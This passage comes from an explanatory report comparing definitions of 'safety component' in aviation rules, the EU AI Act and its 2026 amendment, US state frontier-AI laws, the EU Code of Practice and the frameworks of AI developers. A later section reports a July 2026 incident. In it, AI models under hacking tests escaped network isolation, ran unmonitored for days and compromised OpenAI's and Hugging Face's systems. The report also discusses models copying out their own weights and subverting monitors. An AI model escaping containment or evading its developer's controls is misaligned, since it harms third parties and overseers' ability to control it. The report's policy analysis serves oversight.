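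A related rule, § 25.302, covers systems that affect the loads on an aircraft's structure. Airbus, Bombardier and Canada's regulator wanted to exclude single failures that a manufacturer could show to be extremely improbable. The FAA refused, and Boeing agreed with the agency that manufacturers should assume any single failure can happen, whatever its calculated probability.

One of the new terms already had an older meaning in the same regulations. Two sections from the 1950s, on reversing systems and propeller drag, use "extremely remote" to mean what engineers now call "extremely improbable". On today's figures, the probabilities for the two meanings differ by a factor of 100. The FAA avoided the conflict by defining only the exact phrase "extremely remote failure condition" and explaining the older usage in a paragraph of the preamble. The NRC had feared this kind of conflict when it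 refused to define "important to safety".

### Too early to judge

Manufacturers generally have to meet the regulations in force when they apply for certification, and a major programme typically takes about five years. An aircraft whose maker applied just after the rule took effect in September 2024 would be certified around 2029. Modified versions of existing aircraft can sometimes qualify under older rules, as parts of the 737 MAX did. As of 2026, there is therefore no meaningful accident record under the new definitions. The disclosure duties are also hard to judge from outside, because companies send the information to the FAA and don't have to publish it.

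The joint review had also suggested that manufacturers have safety management systems, which are formal company-wide processes for finding risks and checking that the controls work. Safety+Health's *FAA rule means more aviation entities required to have a safety management* reports that since May 28, 2024, the FAA has required aircraft manufacturers to set them up. Such a system could prompt a company to revisit a function's hazard class when the function changes, which § 25.4 alone does not require.

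## The European Union's "safety component", from machinery to AI

In 2024, the European Union defined "safety component" in its AI Act, which sets rules for AI systems sold or used in the EU. The term came from machinery law, where it had a narrower meaning. EU legislators amended the AI Act's definition in July 2026, before companies had to meet the main duties that depend on it.

### From machine guards to software

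The Machinery Directive of 2006 set four conditions for a safety component. The part had to serve a safety function, its failure had to endanger people, its maker had to sell it separately from the machine, and the machine had to be able to work without it or with an ordinary part in its place. A light curtain that stops a press when someone's hand breaks the beam can meet all four. The steering of a forklift truck could kill someone if it failed, but it doesn't qualify because it is there to drive the truck, not to protect people.

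The directive also listed 17 kinds of safety component, such as emergency stop devices, two-hand controls and seat restraints. The list was indicative, so a part that wasn't on it could still qualify under the four conditions. OSHA's equipment list for chemical plants, by contrast, has no accompanying functional test.

The European list included "logic units", the controllers that trigger protective devices, but the directive did not mention software sold on its own. The Machinery Regulation of 2023, which replaces the directive in January 2027, defines a safety component as physical or digital and expressly includes software. The other conditions stayed much the same. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), certain software can now be a regulated product in its own right.

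### How the AI Act widened the term

Under the original Article 3(14) of the AI Act, a component is a safety component if it fulfils "a safety function" for a product or AI system, or if its failure or malfunctioning "endangers the health and safety of persons or property".

Under machinery law, a safety component must serve a safety function and endanger people if it fails, whereas under the AI Act either is enough. This difference has practical effects, unlike the NRC's mix-up of "and" and "or". AI software that steers a forklift would not be a safety component under machinery law, but it would be one under the AI Act, because a malfunction could injure someone. The AI Act also adds damage to property and drops the conditions that the part be sold separately and that the product be able to work without it.

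The European Commission treats this definition as independent of all the others in EU product law. A company that puts AI into machinery may therefore have to apply two definitions of "safety component" to the same piece of software.

The provider (the company that develops the system or has it developed, and markets it) also has more control over the first test than the second. Whether a system has a safety function depends on its intended purpose, which the provider sets out in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The second test, whether a failure would endanger someone, depends on how the system and the product behave. The Commission's example is software that tunes combustion in a household gas appliance. The software is intended to save energy, but it is still a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide.

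### Two routes to "high-risk"

An AI system classified as a safety component can count as "high-risk" under the AI Act, and high-risk systems need measures such as risk management, checks on training data, technical documentation and a quality management system.

Article 6(1) covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts, toys, medical devices, cars and aircraft, if two conditions are met. First, the AI system must be intended as a safety component of such a product, or be such a product itself. Second, the law must require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks the product before sale. An AI system that recommends music in a toy fails the first condition. Even a dangerous component fails the second if the law lets the manufacturer do all the checking.

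The Commission reads the second condition broadly. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the outside check by following approved technical standards. The Commission still counts those products as requiring the check, so a manufacturer can't avoid the high-risk category by choosing the easier procedure.

The other route is Annex III, a list of uses that are normally high-risk. One entry covers AI systems intended as safety components in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Commission adds that a national government must have identified the operator as critical under a separate directive. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, points out that the same AI system falls outside the entry if its operator has not been identified as critical.

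Both routes concern AI inside products and infrastructure. The duties on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, rest on other terms.

### The Commission's late guidelines

The European Commission was supposed to publish guidelines on classification by February 2, 2026 (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*). It published a draft on May 19. According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, the Commission extended its consultation to July 23 and promised a final version by the end of the year.

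The guidelines will not be binding. The general principles part of the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) says that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy still expects national authorities to start from the guidelines, and advises companies that disagree to keep a record of their reasons. British and American nuclear operators are in much the same position when they depart from a regulator's guide.

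For AI in products, the Commission keeps the failure test but requires the danger to be more than a theoretical possibility. Financial loss, reputational damage and inconvenience don't count, though serious psychological trauma does. A lift's door-timing system qualifies because a malfunction could injure a passenger. A system that decides where to spray farm chemicals also qualifies because it might fail to account for people nearby. Most AI in thermostats, washing machines and televisions is outside the definition because a fault would only cause discomfort or a higher bill.

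The Commission is much stricter about infrastructure. Under its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), a system counts as a safety component "only if it performs one of the following safety functions". The six functions include detecting dangerous situations, detecting the need for maintenance, preventing or limiting physical harm, and supervising another safety system. For most of them, the AI has to directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity.

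This largely excludes a system that isn't meant to protect anyone but could hurt people if it failed, although the definition plainly covers such a system. The Commission might argue that Annex III is limited by purpose because it applies only to systems "intended to be used" as safety components, but it accepts the failure test under Article 6(1), which contains the same phrase.

Some of the infrastructure examples are also hard to reconcile:

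- A system that spots heavy objects on weak bridges is a safety component, and the Commission compares it to an emergency button because the bridges can be managed without it. A traffic-flow analysis system is not a safety component, partly because traffic systems can function without it.
- Systems that merely inform or support staff are excluded, but a real-time translation tool for transport workers is included because it helps them communicate with drivers and passengers.
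- Components designed solely to prevent damage by third parties are excluded. Yet McCann FitzGerald lists AI surveillance of the perimeter of electricity sites among the high-risk examples, and the main purpose of guarding a perimeter is presumably to keep third parties out.

The Commission also treats cybersecurity differently on the two routes. An AI system used solely for cybersecurity can be a safety component of a product if its failure could endanger people or property, but it can't be a safety component in infrastructure. The Commission had less choice about infrastructure because that exclusion comes from an explanatory passage in the AI Act itself.

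A company with a new kind of system has to work out the principle behind the draft's examples, and the examples are inconsistent. They still help a company whose system closely matches one of them, and the final version may correct errors in the draft.

### The complaint and the 2026 amendment

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, amended the definition on July 8, 2026. According to recital 7 of the amending law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the original definition was too unclear for providers to tell whether a system qualified, and it risked classifying more systems as high-risk than the danger justified. In an earlier Council draft, a passage on the term is numbered recital 4a, which suggests that negotiators added it during the talks.

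The recital's complaint is about the whole definition, but much of the breadth comes from the failure test. That test has no limit comparable to "contribute substantially" in the British offshore rules, so almost any software in a car might qualify as a safety component. A cautious provider might therefore classify a harmless feature as high-risk and pay for documentation that does not improve safety.

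However, the Commission's draft makes a strong argument for the failure test. The test makes classification depend on the product's hazards and how much influence the AI has over them, not just on the provider's intent. Without it, a company could take a dangerous system out of the high-risk category by describing it as a convenience. Boeing had a similar incentive to play down the novelty of MCAS.

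Legislators kept the failure test and tried to mark its edges. EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database, has the text of the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. Article 3(14) still contains both of the original tests, followed by a new clause that says when a component fulfils a safety function: when "its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks" to the health and safety of persons or property. Article 6 gains three paragraphs:

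- **Paragraph 1a** says that AI systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control are not safety components.
- **Paragraph 1b** says that, despite paragraph 1a, a system is a safety component if its failure or malfunctioning "would endanger health and safety".
- **Paragraph 1c** says that a product doesn't meet the third-party condition if it needs an outside check only because of other risks, such as radio interference that doesn't affect health or safety.

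The new clause on safety functions probably changes little in practice, because the Commission had used almost the same words in its May draft guidelines. The clause is binding, however, whereas a company could have justified a different reading of the guidelines.

Paragraph 1b removes most of the relief that paragraph 1a grants. A provider can't rely on the word "convenience" if a fault would hurt someone, so it still has to analyse how the system might fail. This is sensible, but it means the amendment saves less work than the list in paragraph 1a suggests.

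Property may be the exception, because Article 3(14) still covers failures that endanger it but paragraph 1b mentions only "health and safety". If a system is used solely for optimisation and its failure could wreck equipment but not injure anyone, paragraph 1a therefore seems to exclude it, and paragraph 1b would not reverse that. However, the definition refers to the "health and safety of persons or property", so a court could decide that the shorter phrase covers both, or that an aspect of a system that endangers property was never "non-safety". Recital 7 does not explain the difference in wording.

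### Later dates and a separate path for machinery

The amending law also postponed the high-risk rules, which would otherwise have applied from August 2026. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk under Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 to those covered by Article 6(1). Parliament and the Council blamed delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

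A provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a particular model of a system before the relevant date can also keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This gives companies a reason to keep an old design even when a redesign would be safer.

The 2026 amendment to the AI Act moved machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I, which sorts product laws into two groups. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A, such as toys and lifts. For products in Section B, which include cars and aircraft, only a few of the Act's articles apply, and the product laws are supposed to impose the high-risk requirements on manufacturers.

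The Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by August 2, 2028. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026), those requirements will cover AI systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act because they are safety components in machinery. The AI Act's broader definition of "safety component" will therefore determine which AI systems must meet the requirements, even though the Machinery Regulation keeps its own, narrower definition.

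### Lane keeping, route optimisation and pump failure

An AI lane-keeping system steers a car back towards the middle of its lane. If the manufacturer says that this prevents crashes, the system has a safety function under either version of the definition. If the manufacturer sells it as a comfort feature, it still qualifies under the original version's failure test because the car could steer unexpectedly into a collision, an example the Commission itself gives. Under the new wording, the manufacturer might call the system "user assistance" and cite paragraph 1a, but paragraph 1b defeats that argument.

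The amendment therefore does not change the classification. Cars need official approval before sale, so the third-party condition is probably met too. But because cars are in Section B, the manufacturer would follow AI requirements through vehicle law, and the high-risk label would have little direct effect.

Suppose a delivery company runs route-optimisation software on a server to tell human drivers which streets to take. A bad route wastes fuel. The software has no safety function, and it probably isn't part of a regulated product, so the definition doesn't apply.

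A navigation system built into the van is a closer case. Under the original wording, a lawyer might have worried that it could send the driver down a flooded road. But the Commission's draft requires more than a theoretical possibility, and the driver can see the flood and stop, so the system was probably not a safety component even before the amendment. Paragraph 1a mainly makes that conclusion easier to defend, by excluding systems used solely for service efficiency.

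If the software plans routes for a driverless truck moving among warehouse workers, the answer depends on what stops the truck from hitting someone. If the planner also controls braking, a fault would endanger people and paragraph 1b applies. If separate sensors stop the truck on any route, the provider can argue that a bad route causes only delay, but it would have to show that the sensors are independent of the planner.

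If the truck worked in a locked hall where it could hit only shelves, the danger to property would have made the planner a safety component under the original definition, but probably wouldn't under the amended text. In all these warehouse cases, the truck would also have to be a kind of machine that needs a third-party assessment, which many machines don't need.

A waterworks uses an AI model to predict when its pumps will break down, so that staff can replace worn bearings in time. The model is not part of a regulated product, so the relevant route to high-risk classification is Annex III, which applies only if the waterworks is a designated critical entity.

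The model has a safety function under both versions if the provider sells it to prevent a loss of pressure that could let contaminated water into the pipes, but not if the provider sells it only to cut repair costs. The original failure test could still have covered a model sold only to cut costs, because wrongly reporting that a pump is healthy may lead staff to cancel an inspection, and the pump may then stop. Under the new wording, paragraph 1a excludes such a model as a tool for service efficiency unless its failure "would endanger" health and safety.

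Whether a wrong prediction endangers people depends largely on the rest of the waterworks. If a second pump starts automatically and an ordinary pressure alarm warns the staff, a wrong prediction costs money. If the town depends on one pump and the operator has stopped routine inspections because it trusts the model, a wrong prediction could make people ill. The Commission asks assessors of infrastructure to consider whether a backup could prevent the harm, which seems right. The provider therefore can't settle the question without knowing how its customer runs the plant.

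The Commission's examples support both answers. Its six safety functions include detecting worn parts whose neglect could directly lead to physical harm, and it classifies an AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network as a safety component. But it excludes predictive maintenance for roads, because other safeguards exist, and for gas pipelines, because the existing safety systems keep working independently. The pump model with a backup resembles the gas pipeline example, while the model without one seems closer to the worn-parts example. If the provider of the model without a backup advertises only lower costs, paragraph 1b may be a firmer basis for classifying it than anything in the draft.

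Whoever makes that judgement may leave no public record of it. Annex III has an exemption for systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, and a provider that uses it must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. A provider that decides its pump model isn't a safety component seems to have no such duty, because the model then falls outside Annex III. National authorities can later evaluate the model, reclassify it and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. For this decision, the AI Act has no equivalent of the record of safety-critical elements that British offshore operators keep.

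## What frontier AI laws and company frameworks define, 2023 to 2026

The AI Act's "safety component" covers AI inside products and infrastructure, such as lifts and waterworks. The companies that train the most capable models face separate rules. Lawmakers in California, New York and the EU built on the companies' own frontier AI safety frameworks when they wrote these rules. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its framework in September 2023, setting out how it would assess catastrophic risks from its models and which safeguards it would apply. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

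The resulting laws define the model, the developer, the harm and the incident in some detail. None of the American state laws defines a safeguard or identifies which parts of a developer's systems matter for safety. The EU's voluntary code and the companies' own frameworks name many safeguards, but the companies can rewrite their frameworks.

### Three state laws from one template

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York amended its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes all three as using "the same core regulatory template". The table compares the three laws with the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

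| | The three state laws | The EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Covered model | A general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | A general-purpose model with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| Developer with the main duties | One with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates | A provider of such a model that signs the Code |
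| Harm | "Catastrophic risk": a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident of certain kinds | "Systemic risk", which always includes weapons such as chemical and biological ones, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation |
| Incident | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | "Serious incident", with a separate term for a near miss |
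| Usual time to report | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Safeguard | No definition | "Systemic risk mitigations", with lists of examples |

A developer can calculate from its own records whether it has passed 10²⁶ operations. Such a threshold becomes outdated as computing gets cheaper, much as OSHA's list of chemicals became outdated. The experts who led the drafting of the EU chapter assumed it would apply to 5 to 15 providers, but warned that hundreds of models might soon exceed the EU's lower threshold.

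California anticipated this problem. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law. These definitions determine who has to comply. The review doesn't have to consider whether the definition of an incident still works or whether the law should define safeguards.

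The state laws define only one part of a developer's systems, the "model weight", which is one of the numbers that training adjusts and that help determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. Someone who copies all of a model's weights has, in effect, copied the model. Large developers must describe how they protect unreleased weights from tampering and theft. Unauthorised access to weights is a critical safety incident if it leads to death or injury. The laws also use the words "mitigations", "controls", "monitoring" and "oversight mechanisms" without defining them.

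Each law requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework covering ten subjects, including capability thresholds, mitigations, outside assessors and the risks of using models inside the company. California's law requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. In all three states the developer chooses the safeguards. One company might describe the software that screens its users' requests but not the isolation of its test computers, and another might do the reverse, without either clearly breaking the law.

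New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework, and up to $3 million for each later violation. French nuclear operators also write their own lists of safety-relevant components, but inspectors can check those lists against a legal definition. New York could adopt a similar definition without another statute if its regulators' powers extend that far. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that the act gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

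Illinois's law takes effect on the same day, but its framework duty starts a year later. The law is the first state law to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). From 2028, an outside auditor must check every year whether a large developer has complied with the law's framework section. The auditor must also write "a detailed assessment" of the developer's internal controls, a term the law does not define.

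The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* protects the auditor's independence reasonably well by barring the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other and barring fees that depend on the findings. But the auditor starts from a framework that the developer wrote without a statutory test, whereas a British offshore verifier starts from a record based on one. If the developer never mentions its test environments, the auditor can raise the omission but has no definition to cite.

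Illinois law classifies people by their role in safety. It defines a "covered employee" as one responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents", and provides for reports from these employees. An engineer who maintains the isolation of a test network would probably qualify, but the law has no corresponding term for the network.

### The EU Code's named safeguards

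The Code of Practice offers providers a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* groups safeguards into safety, security and governance mitigations. Its examples of safety mitigations include filtering training data, screening model inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse some requests, and limiting access to vetted users. Signatories must choose appropriate mitigations, but no particular one is compulsory.

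The chapter's security requirements are firmer. An appendix pairs each security objective with at least one measure. For example, a signatory has to keep a register of every device that stores unreleased weights and install intrusion detection on all its networks and devices. A signatory may replace most of the appendix's measures with others that achieve the same objectives, but it has to justify each substitute to the EU's AI Office.

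One listed measure is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment for running a model. The appendix lists it under insider threats, a term the drafters defined to cover AI models as well as disgruntled employees. The stated objective is to reduce the risk that a model copies its own weights out of the company. A sandbox could achieve that and still let a model under test break into another company's computers. Such a break-in might instead fall under the signatory's general duty to keep systemic risks acceptable.

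The chapter also contains a graded approach, although the drafters don't call it that. The more a signatory relies on a safety mitigation to judge a risk acceptable, the more thoroughly it must test that mitigation. In a hypothetical case, a model would answer questions about making a biological weapon, but a classifier blocks 99% of them, and the provider uses this figure to justify release. The provider would have to test the classifier intensively, including against people trying to get round it. A mild warning on the same product that plays no part in the justification would need little testing.

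This resembles the French nuclear definition, except that the French one also covers anything that checks on a protective function. The EU chapter requires providers to describe all their safety mitigations to the AI Office, but not to identify the equipment each one depends on.

### How a threshold triggers safeguards

Under company frameworks, the developer tests a model for a dangerous capability and applies stronger safeguards if the model reaches a set threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, lists the thresholds in a table beside the company's planned mitigations and its recommendations for the whole industry.

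The first threshold concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. For these models Anthropic plans to keep or improve its existing protections:

- classifiers that screen for dangerous exchanges and are at least as robust as its first generation of such classifiers
- access controls that let trusted users bypass some of this screening
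- bug bounties, threat intelligence and deliberate attacks on its own safeguards to find ways round them
- security controls

Other thresholds cover novel chemical and biological weapons, models that could sabotage an organisation that relies on them, and research automation. For research automation, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development activities and have AI search the logs for signs of trouble.

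The standard "at least as robust" is useful because it rules out replacing a classifier with a weaker one, but an outsider needs test results for both classifiers to check it. A performance standard for an offshore shutdown valve instead gives the verifier a time limit in seconds.

OpenAI uses a similar method. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), it tracks three areas of capability, including one for biological and chemical dangers and one for cybersecurity. In a post about the 2025 revision, OpenAI promised a Safeguards Report on how it designs its protections and verifies that they work. An internal group reviews the report, estimates the remaining risk and advises the company's leaders on whether the model is safe enough to deploy.

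*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published soon after the revision, welcomed the attention to misaligned models used inside the company. It objected that the safeguards sections generally set no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This criticism seems fair, because a company that promises monitoring without specifying how much misbehaviour the monitoring must catch can keep its promise with almost any monitoring.

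Even a specific trigger can be disputed. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first OpenAI model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity, and in February 2026 safety experts claimed that the company had released it without the safeguards against misalignment that the framework required. OpenAI answered that those safeguards applied only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said the model had not demonstrated that ability. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports the exchange.

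The NRC could correct the stray "and" in its definition of "safety-related" because it and the plants agreed on the meaning. In this case the two sides disagreed, and the company had written the text that determined its own duties. The wording matters legally because California's law requires large developers to comply with their published frameworks.

### The parts a threshold depends on

A capability threshold works only if the tests are accurate. Developers run those tests in purpose-built computing environments, and a grader, usually software, scores the results. If the grader marks a dangerous model's successful attempts as failures, the model appears to be below the threshold, so the developer doesn't apply the required safeguards. Similarly, operators at Three Mile Island believed an open relief valve was closed because of its indicator.

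The documents name these supporting parts unevenly. The last column of the table refers to Anthropic's thresholds, plans and industry recommendations.

| Part | State laws | EU Code | Anthropic's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers on requests and answers | Not named | An example of a safety mitigation | Named |
| Isolation around a model under test | Not named | Sandboxes, to stop a model copying itself out | Not named, though "internal compartmentalization" might include it |
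| Monitoring of models used internally | Mentioned in the definition of an incident | Intrusion detection on networks and devices | Named |
| Logs | Not named | An example of monitoring after release | A goal linked to automated research |
| Graders | Not named | Providers must explain how they scored their tests | Not named |

Protections facing a product's users get the most detail. That made sense when misuse by outsiders was the main worry, but Anthropic's goal of logging its own development work suggests that the emphasis is changing. The EU chapter also discusses the test environment, but mainly as a question of scientific validity. Providers have to show that test results are a good guide to behaviour elsewhere.

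A list can name more parts without being more binding. In October 2024 Anthropic published plans for its next level of security that included centralised logs, tight control over access to weights, and an inventory of all the software used in development and deployment. The company's history of the policy, Anthropic (2026), calls these plans "non-binding descriptions". The inventory would be a natural starting point for classifying components, but Anthropic proposed it for security management and did not assign classes.

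### How freely a company can change its terms

Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February 24 and July 8, 2026. Some short changes had large effects. In May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard had to protect against. Previously, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

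In 2024 the company also disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. It said that the delay had produced better tests and that a longer interval would avoid rushed ones, which may well be right. But a nuclear operator that missed a testing deadline in its licence would have needed the regulator's agreement to change the deadline.

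Anthropic called Version 3.0 of its policy, effective February 24, 2026, a "comprehensive rewrite". The earlier policy had committed the company to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The new one separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and no longer commits Anthropic to doing the latter unilaterally. Anthropic sets its detailed goals in a separate roadmap and describes them as "not hard commitments". In the roadmap, Anthropic (2026) reports its progress and sets new goals as it meets the old ones.

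Anthropic argued that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research. GovAI thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it wouldn't follow. It added that the overall effect would depend on how Anthropic applied the changes and how other companies reacted. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

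A safeguard commitment is useful to outsiders partly because they can plan around it. The rewrite made that harder, even if the new text describes the company's intentions more accurately. Not all the revisions loosened the policy. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to approve the company's choice of outside reviewers.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI also reserved the option in 2025 to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that overall risk did not increase.

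The state laws place few limits on such changes. A large developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need approval and can publish after the change has taken effect. French nuclear operators, by contrast, had to assess the consequences before they removed an item from their lists. New York also penalizes developers for breaching their own frameworks, so a developer can reduce its exposure to penalties by promising less.

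Anthropic may be legally bound by a document other than its voluntary policy. The company states in a footnote that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence. Where California's law sets specific thresholds, the company addresses them in "separate compliance frameworks". The same term can therefore cover different events in the two documents. Readers who want to know which safeguards Anthropic is legally obliged to maintain have to consult the compliance document, which doesn't necessarily change when the better-known policy does.

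### The safeguards that failed in July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models when the models escaped the environment meant to isolate them from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal-only research model, which OpenAI had never intended to release, according to its earlier update (2026). Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

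According to OpenAI's account, network isolation and the restrictions on how the models could communicate both failed, and the models exploited weaknesses in infrastructure that the tests shared with other work. The model that escaped was not monitored at all, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The models were also running with reduced safeguards.

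Developers have a good reason to reduce safeguards in such a test. A model trained to refuse hacking requests may also refuse the test, and the developer then learns little about what it could do if someone removed the refusals. The EU chapter requires providers to give their test teams access to the version with the fewest safety mitigations. But protection during the test then depends mostly on the test environment, because the safeguards that the frameworks describe in most detail are partly or wholly switched off.

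The frameworks' focus on release also suited this case poorly. OpenAI had presented its Safeguards Reports as a guide to deployment decisions, but it never planned to deploy the research model. However, its framework did cover misalignment during internal use. Fortune pointed out that the models in the July incident had reportedly operated independently for days, which would seem to meet OpenAI's condition of long-range autonomy. If so, the framework already required safeguards against misalignment in July, and OpenAI failed to apply it.

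It is also uncertain whether the escape was a "critical safety incident" under California's law. The models' conduct fits two of the law's descriptions of catastrophic risk, because they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But three of the four kinds of incident require harm to people or the materialisation of a catastrophic risk, and OpenAI's account describes compromised computers.

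The fourth kind doesn't require an injury. It applies when a model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. There is an exception for tests designed to provoke that behaviour, but it probably doesn't apply here because the tests were about hacking. Breaking out of an isolated network certainly subverts a control, but lawyers could dispute whether exploiting a software flaw is a deceptive technique.

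Under this wording, a model that tricks a monitoring system may trigger the duty to report, but a developer that never installed monitoring would have no such incident to report. The law would work better here if it identified the safeguards a developer should have, since their absence could then trigger the duty too.

The EU chapter is clearer about models it covers. A signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, which explicitly includes cyberattacks. It may also have to reassess its framework after a near miss, in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. It is less clear how the chapter applies to a prototype that a company never puts on the market. That question doesn't arise in California, where the definition of a frontier model depends on computing power, whether or not the developer releases the model.

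After the incident, OpenAI paused some work that could execute code or reach the internet. It then introduced sandboxing, network isolation and continuous security testing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, that it was strengthening "monitoring, alignment, and containment safeguards across all stages of the training process". These safeguards cover more than the decision to release a model, and they give containment the same importance as the model's own behaviour.

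OpenAI also said that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. The Next Web reports that the company now requires a new kind of monitoring for its most capable training runs. The monitoring checks a model's output at the level of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and adds roughly 20 percent to the computing a run needs. Because the monitoring adds so much computing, it matters a great deal which runs count as the "most capable", and OpenAI currently makes that decision itself.

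## Classifying a frontier AI developer's safeguards: a worked example

The American state laws on frontier AI leave each developer to choose and describe its own safeguards. An engineer could instead apply the definitions from nuclear power, offshore oil and product law, and see which safeguards they pick out. Take an invented company that trains large language models and sells access to them over the internet. An inspector might ask about eight items:

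- the trained model, which has learned to refuse most harmful requests
- a misuse classifier, a smaller AI model that reads each request and blocks those it judges dangerous
- an output monitor, another AI model that reads each answer and can stop it before the user sees it
- the isolation of the test environment, which keeps a model under test off the internet
- access control on the model's weights, to prevent theft
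- a capability evaluation suite, a set of tests of whether a new model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon
- a training grader, software that scores the model's answers during training so that it learns to give more answers like the high-scoring ones
- the staff who can halt a deployment

### Applying the four tests

These tests weren't written for AI developers, so they need adapting. Read literally, the US "safety-related" criteria exclude everything the company owns, because it has no reactor. The three reactor purposes might be replaced with keeping the weights inside the company, stopping the model when necessary, and preventing or limiting severe harm to the public. The company also needs a list of design-basis events. Suppose it chose two, a user who wants help with a weapon and an outsider who tries to steal the weights, but didn't think of a model breaking out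 of its test environment.

In the British offshore test, the company's computers and software replace the installation and its plant, and a major accident is one in which the model contributes to death or serious injury. The risk-based categories are those of § 50.69, where RISC-1 items are safety-related and significant to risk, and RISC-2 items are significant to risk but not safety-related. The EU test is the AI Act's definition of "safety component" as amended in July 2026. Other reasonable substitutions could give different results.

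| Item | US safety-related | UK safety-critical element | Risk-based category | EU safety component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Yes, for its refusals | Yes | RISC-1, by judgement | Probably |
| Misuse classifier | Yes | Yes | RISC-1 | Yes |
| Output monitor | Yes | Yes | RISC-1 | Yes |
| Test-environment isolation | No | Yes | RISC-2, by judgement | No |
| Access control on weights | Yes | Yes | RISC-1 | Doubtful |
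| Capability evaluation suite | No | Yes | RISC-2 | No |
| Training grader | No | Probably | RISC-2, by judgement | No |
| Staff who can halt a deployment | No | No | None | No |

The classifier and the monitor qualify under every test because each has one protective function and performs it at the moment of danger, as a relief valve does. The EU label would have little effect, though, because it wouldn't trigger the AI Act's high-risk duties. The company's service is neither a product covered by the EU safety laws listed in the Act nor part of critical infrastructure.

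**Test-environment isolation.** The US test excludes the isolation only because the company left breakouts off its list of events. If the company adds them, the isolation becomes safety-related even though it hasn't changed. The British test includes it either way, because one purpose of the isolation is to prevent a major accident. A panel applying § 50.69 could also include it as a layer of defence, even if the risk analysts had not modelled a breakout. The EU test excludes it because a test environment isn't a component of anything the company sells.

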